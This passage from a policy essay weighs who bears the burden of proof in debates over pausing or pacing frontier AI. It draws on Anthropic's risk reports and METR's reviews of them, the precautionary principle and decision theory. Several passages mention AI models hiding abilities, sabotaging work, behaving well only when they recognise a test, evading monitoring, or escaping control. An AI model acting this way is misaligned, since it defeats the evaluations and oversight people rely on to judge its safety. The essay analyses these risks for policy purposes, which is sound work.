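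The analogies are better evidence about who controls information. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped its campaign for delay, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". A company that knows more than the public about a risk can keep the evidence weak and then cite its weakness. It can do this whether the hidden evidence is alarming or reassuring, so the selection of harmful cases weakens this part of the argument less.

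The reporting rules that Casper and colleagues propose have drawbacks too. They regard the risk of unnecessary paperwork as negligible next to the possible harms of AI. They answer the fear that reporting rules will lead to heavier regulation by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. The history of American nuclear power gives some reason for doubt, since its regulators kept adding requirements. But reporting rules are a much smaller burden than a halt to development, so the case for them can rest on much weaker evidence than the case for a pause.

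Casper and colleagues draw a similar line between rules about how developers work, such as a duty to report incidents, and limits on what developers may do with their systems. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay limits, though not always a decisive one. A pause is the most drastic kind of limit, so their argument does not relieve advocates of a pause of Belrose's burden. But it does weaken the position of anyone who opposes a pause for lack of evidence and also opposes the rules that would produce that evidence.

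## The view that developers must show safety before going on

Others reject Belrose's presumption that development may continue. They hold that anyone who creates a risk to others must show that the risk is acceptable, and that a developer who has not shown this should stop until it has. The law already works this way for new medicines, airliners and nuclear power plants, and companies must supply the evidence themselves.

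Such rules can vary greatly in strictness. In 1937 an American company sold an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Since 1962 companies have had to wait for the agency's approval. Both laws require evidence from the company, but the 1938 law let a drug go on sale if the agency had not reached a decision, while the 1962 law keeps it off the market.

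Supporters have two main reasons for putting the burden on developers. First, developers choose to take the risk and collect much of the profit, while many of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Second, developers know the most about their own systems but also have the strongest motive to think well of them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that any ethics panel would object to letting people judge the dangers of a product on which their careers and stock options depend.

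### From the precautionary principle to AI

The general form of this view is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The declaration doesn't require anyone to prove anything. In January 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin went further, writing that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

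Yampolskiy makes the same demand of AI developers, "just like with any other product or service". That comparison is too sweeping, since nobody has to prove that a chair or a spreadsheet is safe before selling it. His standard is also far higher than a drug regulator's, because he would require developers to show that their AI will be safe whatever its abilities, however users customise it, whatever it learns, and for as long as anyone uses it.

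Yampolskiy concedes that this is a very high standard. He compares it to the impractical task of proving that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, and expects a highly capable AI to be even harder to prove safe. He hopes at best to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". Even a 1% chance of safe behaviour would satisfy that, and no regulator would accept such odds for an airliner. If developers cannot meet the standard even in principle, imposing it amounts to a ban, and its supporters need to justify a ban.

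### A burden in two stages

The Wingspread statement applies only to activities that threaten harm, so someone has to establish the threat before the burden of proof shifts. Some people who want AI developers to prove safety make this step explicit. They say critics must first show that a kind of technology could plausibly be dangerous, and then each developer must show that its own system is safe.

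Supporters of this view usually cite nuclear energy as an example. Someone who knew only that engineers planned to mine and refine some ore would have had no grounds for demanding proof of safety. But once physicists had explained what a chain reaction could do, it would have been wrong to wait for Hiroshima, or even the first test explosion, before asking the builders to show that an accident was unlikely.

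American employment law assigns the burden of proof in a similar way. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, once a worker shows that a hiring test screens out far more applicants of one race than of another, the employer must prove that the test is necessary for the job.

Dividing the burden of proof answers part of Belrose's argument. She is right that requiring every inventor to prove safety would have stifled a great deal of innovation. But few inventions gave anyone a credible reason to fear for humanity before they existed. Without such a reason, inventions like the bicycle and the telephone would not have reached the second stage, where developers must prove safety.

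The difficulty is how to interpret "plausibly". If it means more likely than not, even many people who worry about AI would say that critics have not met their burden. If a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough, critics met it years ago. Supporters of the two-stage rule usually say that critics have already met the burden, and cite surveys of AI researchers. They can now also cite the break-in at Hugging Face.

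Opponents of a pause have used the two-stage rule to argue against it. They say that approving models one at a time resembles drug regulation, whereas a pause demands proof that AI in general can be safe, which no single company can supply. Supporters of a pause reply that nuclear weapons treaties don't deal with each design separately. They add that a pause with an exemption for any developer who proves its system safe is the same rule as compulsory approval, because in both cases the developer must wait until somebody is convinced. That is logically correct, but in practice it matters whether an agency has to read the evidence and answer by some date, because without one a developer has nobody to convince.

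### What a developer has to produce

In several dangerous industries, companies meet the burden of proof with a safety case, a structured argument for safety. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure, although the company did not need anyone's permission to continue.

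A safety case starts with a claim, which must specify the systems it covers and the level of risk. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low. A claim can also cover systems that don't exist yet. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's first attempt covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and any future model within a stated range.

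How Anthropic words its risk rating affects how much it has to prove. It had earlier rated its misalignment risk "very low", but moved the rating to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Unlike a drug company, which cannot decide for itself how safe its drug has to be, Anthropic also chooses its own thresholds, and it had just changed the one for automated AI research.

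An argument then connects the claim to things people can check. Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that its monitoring would probably stop a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment.

The most important of these claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four subclaims about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, its training of the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each subclaim goes no further than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so Anthropic has to rely on the four together.

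How strong the four kinds of evidence are together depends on how independent they are. Say someone starts with even odds, and each kind of evidence is three times as likely if the model has no hidden misalignment. If the four are independent, the odds against hidden misalignment become 81 to 1, so its chance falls to just over 1%. But one flaw could affect all four. For example, if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, the four together may be little stronger than one alone, which leaves a chance of about 25%.

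The evidence can come from tests, from records of how people have used a model, or from staff who work with it. Each source can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's list of limitations includes models that recognise when someone is testing them and abilities that change suddenly as models get larger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a more ordinary failure. For eleven months, the company did not notice a gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that help to keep people from using models for chemical and biological weapons. When it found the gap, it had to worsen a rating it had already published.

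Finally, someone outside the company has to check the work. Anthropic included a review by Claude, but Claude is its own model, so this hardly counts as an outside check. Anthropic also sent the work to METR, an outside group.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed two versions, from February and March 2026, of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it considered several of the report's subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it knew of minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It said it was more confident that the risk was very low because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

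The argument supported the conclusion less well in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company instead relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

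Sixteen people are very few for this purpose. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all of them had given the same answer, up to about 17% of the whole staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR also objected to the wording of the questions and the small choice of answers, and its own research had shown that people judge such matters badly. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

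METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field.

In October three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the claim about misalignment in Anthropic's August report. They describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as fairly lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

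Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

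Their most serious criticism was that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A test that gives the same reassuring result whether the risk is low or high provides no evidence that the risk is low, however carefully a company runs it.

### Accepting a claim that its proponent has not proved

In May, METR held that Anthropic had not proved its claim, but also that the claim was true. These positions are compatible because the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the claim, whereas a belief should depend on all the evidence, no matter who supplied it. A drug company might run a trial that is too small to prove anything about a drug that other researchers have already found harmless. Doctors could reasonably believe that the drug was safe, but they would have no reason to trust the company's next trial.

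What a government should do in such a case depends on where the missing evidence came from. In March, some of it came from weeks of public use. A developer can collect that kind of evidence only by releasing the model, so the developer cannot use it to justify the release. Public use also reveals little about rare disasters. If a model caused a catastrophe once every ten years on average, about 99% of six-week periods would pass without one. Public use is better evidence about what a model can do, because many people try to get as much out of the model as possible.

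In October the reassurance rested on the models' limited capabilities, so every improvement weakens it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety has to rest on safeguards and alignment, which were the parts METR trusted least. A regulator could therefore accept METR's conclusion and leave the existing models in use, but refuse to let Anthropic train a much stronger one on the same argument.

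### How much proof the proposals demand

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories wanted the ban to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably.

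This condition is harder to meet than a safety case, because a company could write an excellent one and still fail if enough scientists disagreed with it. A company also couldn't meet it by persuading one friendly auditor. The condition requires public support too, which drug regulators never ask for and technical evidence can't supply. The statement doesn't restrict weaker AI, so someone would have to decide when a project counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and it doesn't specify who has to prove that.

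Amodei proposed a more moderate system in November 2026, based on five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new leading model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, using a defined procedure intended to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

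Most of this plan resembles the drug law of 1938, in that the company must hand over its evidence but may go on unless the government finds a reason to stop it. The plan is stricter about models that reach certain capability thresholds. The government could block these if they came "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, however good its safety argument.

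Amodei's plan assumes that companies will be able to show that their models are safe enough. He writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", though not zero. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter as thezvi, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei owes an argument here by his own rule that developers should justify what they do. The argument matters because, if the claim is false, his safeguards would at best turn into the pause he opposes.

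The AI Futures Project thinks there is already enough evidence to slow down. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and embarrassing security failures at AI companies as proof that development at full speed is unsafe. This evidence meets the first stage of the two-stage burden for the whole industry at once. Lifland proposes a pause so that no one builds AI that could threaten human survival until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

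Lifland supports Amodei's risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. He also likes the waiting period but thinks it is much too short. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay it by only two or three days. Lifland stresses that these estimates are medians and are very uncertain.

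Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit on AI development that requires no judgement about safety. Companies would report how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. They would limit that share to 15%, which they estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to set up something more durable.

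| Proposal | What developers may do in the meantime | What would allow them to do more | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Build anything short of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Scientists and the public |
| Amodei's plan | Train and use models after assessing and testing them | Safety and security that keep up with capabilities | Government, with outside testers |
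| Larsen and Dean's limit | Research with a fixed share of their computing power | No proof of safety raises the limit | An auditor who checks computing records |
| Lifland's pause | Use existing models, without AI research and development | High confidence in a method for building AI safely, or failed talks with a China set on racing | Governments |

### Are safety cases the right basis for slowing down?

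Westover argues that governments should not rely on safety cases now, though he does not object to them in principle. The rule he has in mind would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if it fails.

His first objection is that deployment is only one of the dangers. Even if auditors could always tell whether deploying a model would cause harm, a company could still develop the methods for a dangerous model, and a hostile government could steal them. Waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous to deploy is also risky, because the company may be less able to stop than it thinks. Other countries will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice. If deploying a model or testing it for dangerous behaviour can lead to a halt, companies have a reason to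 do less of both, and the public will know less about what AI can do.

This objection applies less to Amodei's plan, which also covers training, internal use and security. Westover's other main objection, which applies to both, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, companies would press them to say yes, and dangerous development would continue with official approval. Auditors might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

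METR's reviews give this objection some support. Under the rule Westover describes, development would stop if the auditor was unconvinced. In May, METR was unconvinced by Anthropic's argument but believed its conclusion. Strictly applied, the rule would have required a halt, but an auditor would probably not stop a company over a risk it considered very low. More likely, the company would have revised its report and carried on. Companies would learn from such a rule that a weak argument is good enough as long as the models are still fairly harmless. The reviews also show that outside experts can find serious faults in a safety argument and publish them, which Westover's picture of a rubber stamp would not lead us to expect. But METR had no power to stop anything, so nobody knows how it would have behaved under pressure.

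A fixed limit avoids these judgements but treats careful and reckless companies alike. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that slowing companies according to their risk would be ideal if governments did it well, because companies could then gain by making their systems safer, and might even agree to use safer methods that were ten times less efficient. But they worried that malicious or incompetent governments could abuse such a system, since it depends so much on judgement. Limits on computing power are therefore a reasonable choice for now, but a weaker one as a permanent rule.

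### Safety that nobody can prove in advance

Supporters of this view say they aren't asking for certainty, which regulators don't demand from other industries either. For a large airliner, the usual target is that any failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Supporters use this comparison to respond to the objection that it seems unfair to demand proof if nobody can prove that an advanced AI is safe.

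Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from its parts rather than by flying it for a billion hours. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This works because engineers know the failure rates and can keep the systems separate. They have no such figures for the parts of a neural network, and those parts are not independent.

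To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that a model does something disastrous less than once in a million tasks, a company would have to watch it complete about three million tasks without a disaster. Even that would prove little if the model could detect that it was being tested. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous could lower that estimate to 0.1% only with evidence about 250 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous.

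The comparison with aircraft shows that the standard can be reasonable in principle, but not that AI developers can meet it. Developers of weak models can, by showing that their models can't do much harm. For models that could cause a catastrophe, the standard amounts to a ban until the science improves. Some supporters welcome that, including Westover, who wants an international ban until a science of building powerful AI safely exists. But they can't also present the standard as an ordinary product rule that a diligent company could meet next year.

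### Precaution against precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precautions. Strict drug approval, for example, protects patients from harmful medicines but also keeps helpful ones from people who will die without them. If whoever creates a risk must first prove it acceptable, a government that delays a drug would have to prove that the delay is safe. The same goes for a pause in AI, which could cause deaths by delaying cures, as Bostrom argues, or let a hostile country take the lead.

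It is unconvincing to reply that the Wingspread statement puts the burden on people who want to do something and that a pause means doing nothing, because a government has to act to impose and enforce a pause. A better reply is that the risks differ in size. In the LessWrong post *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) calls the stakes of overregulating AI minuscule compared with those of underregulating it. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to forget about it for very long if it was as valuable as people say. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again.

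Sunstein's view is compatible with this reply, since he accepts special precautions against catastrophes. But the reply depends on comparing possible losses rather than on the precautionary principle. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or who agrees with Barnett that a pause could last for generations, will make the same comparison and reach a different conclusion. The precautionary principle cannot settle that dispute, because each side can point to a serious harm that the other has not ruled out.

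### Rivals without the burden

A drug regulator can hold foreign companies to the same standard as domestic ones, because both need its permission to sell in the country. An AI regulator has no such power over AI that a foreign company trains and uses abroad, even though that AI could break into computers anywhere. Belrose's point about countries with looser rules therefore applies to a safety requirement too. Amodei gives a similar reason for rejecting a pause: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

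Westover answers that the United States is several months ahead of China. He thinks the lead is larger than it looks, because much of China's progress draws on American work and would slow down if American progress did. He recognises that this depends on security, since a company that cannot protect its methods may lose its lead whatever its pace. He also admits that safety cases could delay American companies so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

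A lead of several months gives a government time to demand risk assessments, outside tests and better surveys of staff. But if the science needed for a convincing safety case takes many years, as Lifland expects, the United States could insist on one only as long as China imposed the same burden on its own developers.

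## The view that the costs of error set the standard of proof

Belrose puts the burden of proof on people who want a pause, and Yampolskiy puts it on developers. On another view, neither side bears a fixed burden, because how sure people must be before they act depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A driver who thinks there is a 10% chance that the brakes are failing should have them checked but not scrap the car. The evidence is the same in both decisions, but scrapping a car with good brakes is a much bigger loss than spending an hour on a needless check.

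This differs from the precautionary principle, which assigns the burden before anyone has compared the costs.

### John Kaplan's rule for juries

The American law professor John Kaplan worked out such a rule for trials in his 1968 article *Decision Theory and the Fact-Finding Process*. A jury can make two mistakes: convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. Let *Di* be the harm of wrongly convicting and *Dg* the harm of wrongly acquitting. If the probability of guilt is *P*, a conviction has an expected harm of (1 − *P*) × *Di* and an acquittal has an expected harm of *P* × *Dg*. The jury should convict when acquitting has the larger expected harm. As Ligertwood shows in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), this simplifies to

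*P* > 1 / (1 + *Dg*/*Di*).

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. That is close to the figure legal scholars often suggest for proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, mistakes in either direction are about equally bad, which gives the civil standard of one half. But people disagree about how bad each mistake is. In 1972, Britain's Criminal Law Revision Committee wrote that convicting the guilty is as much in the public interest as acquitting the innocent. Ligertwood points out that one half would then be enough in criminal trials too.

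He also describes a case in which the rule gives a disturbing result. A district has suffered a series of burglaries, and the man on trial has a bad record, no job and no family to support. A jury might decide that freeing a serial burglar would be terrible and that wrongly convicting this man would do little harm. Under John Kaplan's formula, it should then convict him on slight evidence. Courts, however, require criminal juries to apply the same standard to everyone. In Australian civil courts, by contrast, many judges have required stronger proof when a finding would have graver consequences, following a 1938 divorce case, *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw*.

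The burglary case shows how someone who wants a particular verdict can get it by exaggerating one of the harms. A lecture handout on John Kaplan's article, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, adds that people should also consider what happens to the whole system when courts repeatedly use the costs of error to set the standard of proof. A government that recalculated the standard of proof for every dispute about AI would give lobbyists a reason to inflate their estimates each time.

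### Costs of error in science

The philosopher Richard Rudner had already applied the idea to science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously decided how sure they needed to be.

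The philosopher of science Heather Douglas wrote in 2009 that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly", as quoted in *Inductive Risk*. In her view, values may affect how much evidence scientists demand, but they should not count as reasons to think a claim true.

If Rudner is right, the costs of error affect what scientists accept as well as what people do. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and should leave the decisions to whoever has to act. In his example, a test finds no live virus in a sample of polio vaccine. The result might justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, so nobody can say whether the evidence is strong enough without knowing who will receive the vaccine.

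Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who gives a hypothesis a probability of 90% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 90%. He is partly right, because a forecaster has to stop checking at some point and should check longer when more is at stake. But high stakes don't justify reporting 95% when the evidence supports 90%. Jeffrey's division of labour also suits AI forecasts better, since investors, schools and legislatures use the same forecasts and would lose different things if the forecasts were wrong.

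### The thresholds for preparing and pausing

To apply the rule to AI, let *p* be the probability that progress will be fast. Let *C* be the cost of acting if progress turns out to be slow, and *L* the loss from not acting if it turns out to be fast. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. It is better to act when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

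*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters, so the units are arbitrary. Suppose needless preparation costs 1 and being unprepared for fast progress costs 50. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. A needless pause costs much more than needless preparation. If it costs 40 and failing to pause costs 60, the threshold is 40%. If the pause would avert only a quarter of that loss of 60, perhaps because some countries ignored it, *L* falls to 15 and the threshold rises to about 73%.

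| Action | *C* | *L* | Probability needed | If fast progress has a 30% chance | If it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | 1 | 50 | 2% | Prepare | Prepare |
| Pause that averts the whole loss | 40 | 60 | 40% | Do not pause | Pause |
| Pause that averts a quarter of the loss | 40 | 15 | 73% | Do not pause | Do not pause |

Someone who gives fast progress a 30% chance can therefore support preparing and oppose a pause without contradicting themselves.

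The case for preparing also depends less on the assumptions than the case for pausing does. The formula includes the cost of a pause only if progress turns out to be slow, but a pause also delays useful AI if progress is fast. If a pause costs 40 either way, it is worthwhile only when *p* × 60 is more than 40, which raises the threshold from 40% to 67%. A pause that averts a loss of only 15 is then never worthwhile. The threshold for preparing stays at about 2%. Fast progress may also be harmless. An even chance of that halves the average loss. In the original calculation, this raises the threshold for a fully effective pause from 40% to 57%, but the threshold for preparing only to about 4%.

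A court usually has to choose between two verdicts. According to the MIT handout, it can't hold someone partly liable in proportion to the probability of guilt. Governments have more choices, including pacing. Suppose that pacing causes a loss of 10 if progress is slow and prevents a loss of 30 if progress is fast. Pacing is then better than doing nothing if the probability of fast progress is above 25%. Compared with pacing, a pause causes an extra loss of 30 if progress is slow and prevents an extra loss of 30 if progress is fast, so it is better than pacing only above 50%. At 45%, a pause would be better than doing nothing but worse than pacing. Advocates of a pause therefore have to show that it is better than both inaction and milder measures.

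### Does the burden reverse with the stakes?

In September 2026, adgeo used an informal version of this rule to argue that METR's curve puts the burden of proof on optimists when the decision is whether to buy AI stocks, but on sceptics when the worry is a catastrophe. The two decisions do need different standards of proof. Suppose that AI shares will lose 60% of their value if progress stalls and gain 40% if the trend continues. Buying them makes sense only if the trend has more than a 60% chance of continuing. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should not buy the shares but should still prepare for dangerous AI, because 50% is far above the 2% needed to justify preparing. adgeo took a similar position, worrying about AI but declining to invest savings in it.

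The probability is 50% in both decisions. Someone who said 50% when buying shares and 95% when discussing catastrophe would be treating fear as evidence, which is the use of values that Douglas rules out. adgeo's comparison makes this mistake easy because it compares an action, buying shares, with the belief that a dangerous AI is coming. Buying shares should instead be compared with preparing or pausing.

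adgeo also considers only one disaster in each case, although each decision can go wrong in two ways. An investor who stays out may miss a large gain, and a government may pause for nothing. With both mistakes counted, adgeo's conclusion holds for preparing. Opponents have to show that the chance of fast progress is below about 2%, which is difficult when METR's measurements have risen for years. But to oppose a pause on these figures, a sceptic only has to show that the chance is below 40%, or below 73% if the pause would avert just a quarter of the loss.

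### The evidence dilemma

Governments usually encounter this problem as the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by 96 experts, warned that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that if governments wait, a sudden leap in AI's abilities might make it impossible to reduce the harm (Bengio, 2025). The next edition added that early action can do harm and can entrench measures that don't work (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

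Other official bodies have adopted the idea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the dilemma in full, and the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) gives a similar warning.

People who want to wait for strong evidence are implicitly setting a high threshold for acting, which reflects a view about how bad each mistake would be. If someone requires a 95% probability before acting, *C*/(*C* + *L*) must be 0.95, so *C* must be 19 times *L*, meaning that acting needlessly would be 19 times as bad as failing to act when it mattered. Someone could conceivably believe that about a pause, but it is very hard to believe about a rule that makes companies report accidents. The evidence dilemma therefore mostly disappears for measures that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary. It is hardest for measures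 such as a pause, where both mistakes would do serious harm.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, grants that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but argues that waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option when the harm could be severe. It therefore addresses some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the AI capabilities that would make them possible. It expects people to foresee the deferred risks in time if safety research speeds up along with AI progress.

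Deferring a risk is reasonable only if the tests that would reveal it still work when it arrives. That condition is hard to meet. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell several times faster from early 2026 than before, and METR had run short of tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be very valuable when a decision is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about the environment. A government that keeps a forest can still clear it for farmland later, but it cannot get the old forest back after clearing it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest to explain the idea.

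Suppose that farmland will be worth 100 next year. The forest will be worth either 180 or 20, with equal probability, depending on whether scientists find anything valuable in it. On average the forest is also worth 100, so a government that has to decide now gets 100 either way. If it can wait until the scientists report, it keeps the forest when the forest is worth 180 and clears it when it is worth 20. Its average outcome is then (180 + 100)/2, or 140. The extra 40 is the value of the information it gains by waiting, which economists call quasi-option value. If *F* is the value of the forest and *A* the value of the farmland, the general formula is

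average of max(*F*, *A*) − max(average *F*, average *A*).

The value of being able to learn before choosing can never be negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that generations of analysts, himself included, had ignored this value by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages. He also stressed that waiting has this value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still choose afterwards.

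The same reasoning applies to a pause. With *C* = 40, *L* = 60 and an even chance of fast progress, the expected cost is 20 for pausing now and 30 for never pausing. Suppose the government could instead wait a year and then know for certain whether progress was fast. If the delay made 10 of the 60 unavoidable, waiting would be the best choice, with an expected cost of 5. If it made 50 unavoidable, waiting would have an expected cost of 25, so the government should pause now. If the government learned nothing during the year, it would face the same choice later with less time.

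Each side says that the other's choice is the irreversible one. Supporters of a pause compare building superintelligence to clearing the forest, because nobody may be able to undo it, whereas a government can end a pause. Opponents reply that a pause might never end, as Barnett fears, and that the deaths of people waiting for a cure are also irreversible. The OECD finds the same pattern in climate policy, where nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions or undo the warming that happens without cuts.

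Irreversibility alone therefore favours neither side, and people have to compare how hard each mistake would be to undo. A short pause with an agreed end is easier to reverse than a superintelligence that has escaped human control. An open-ended pause enforced by new institutions would be harder to reverse than a short one, so the comparison is closer.

How people learn also matters. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But researchers learn about AI partly by building it, so a pause reduces what they learn while they wait. This loss would have been greater in 2023, when Belrose raised it, than it would be now, because researchers now have much stronger models to study.

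Governments can also learn more while they wait by adopting reporting rules. Casper and colleagues recommend such rules and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all had substantial room to adopt more of them.

Few researchers have measured quasi-option value, but the OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests that did. Quasi-option value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about value, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. If AI is similar, people who disagree about a pause will gain more from settling what *C* and *L* are than from arguing about irreversibility.

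### Commitments that take effect later

Another way to handle uncertainty is to decide in advance what to do if AI reaches a stated level of ability. Bengio and colleagues call such plans "if-then commitments". For example, a company might promise to add security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if its model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which contain commitments like this.

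The responses vary widely. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI promised to stop developing a model with "critical" abilities until its safeguards met a set standard. Under its framework, Meta would withhold a high-risk model and stop developing a critical-risk one. Nvidia required an independent committee, such as its own AI ethics committee, to approve the riskiest models.

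Conditional commitments make it easier for people with different forecasts to agree. Someone who thinks an AI ability is decades away loses little by promising to stop when it appears, and someone who expects it next year gets a promise they think will soon take effect. They don't have to agree first on how likely the ability is, but they do have to agree that it would justify stopping, so they still need similar views about how harmful it would be to stop or continue by mistake.

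A commitment also needs its own standard of proof. A company could act only once tests prove that a model has the dangerous ability, or as soon as tests fail to rule it out. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that further tests would show their models had crossed a threshold. This put the burden of proof on showing that the models were safe. That is sensible for safeguards that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, which is also why preparing requires less proof. A false alarm would do much more harm if the commitment were to halt development.

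The trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose that a company considers a certain time horizon dangerous and sets its trigger at a quarter of that length. After the trigger, the company would have about 13 months if horizons grow 3.6-fold a year, the slowest rate in METR's estimates, and about six months if they grow 17-fold a year, the fastest. Six months may be enough to improve a company's security, but it is far too short to pass most laws. Governments that want to rely on a trigger would need to pass the law in advance and have it take effect only when the trigger is reached.

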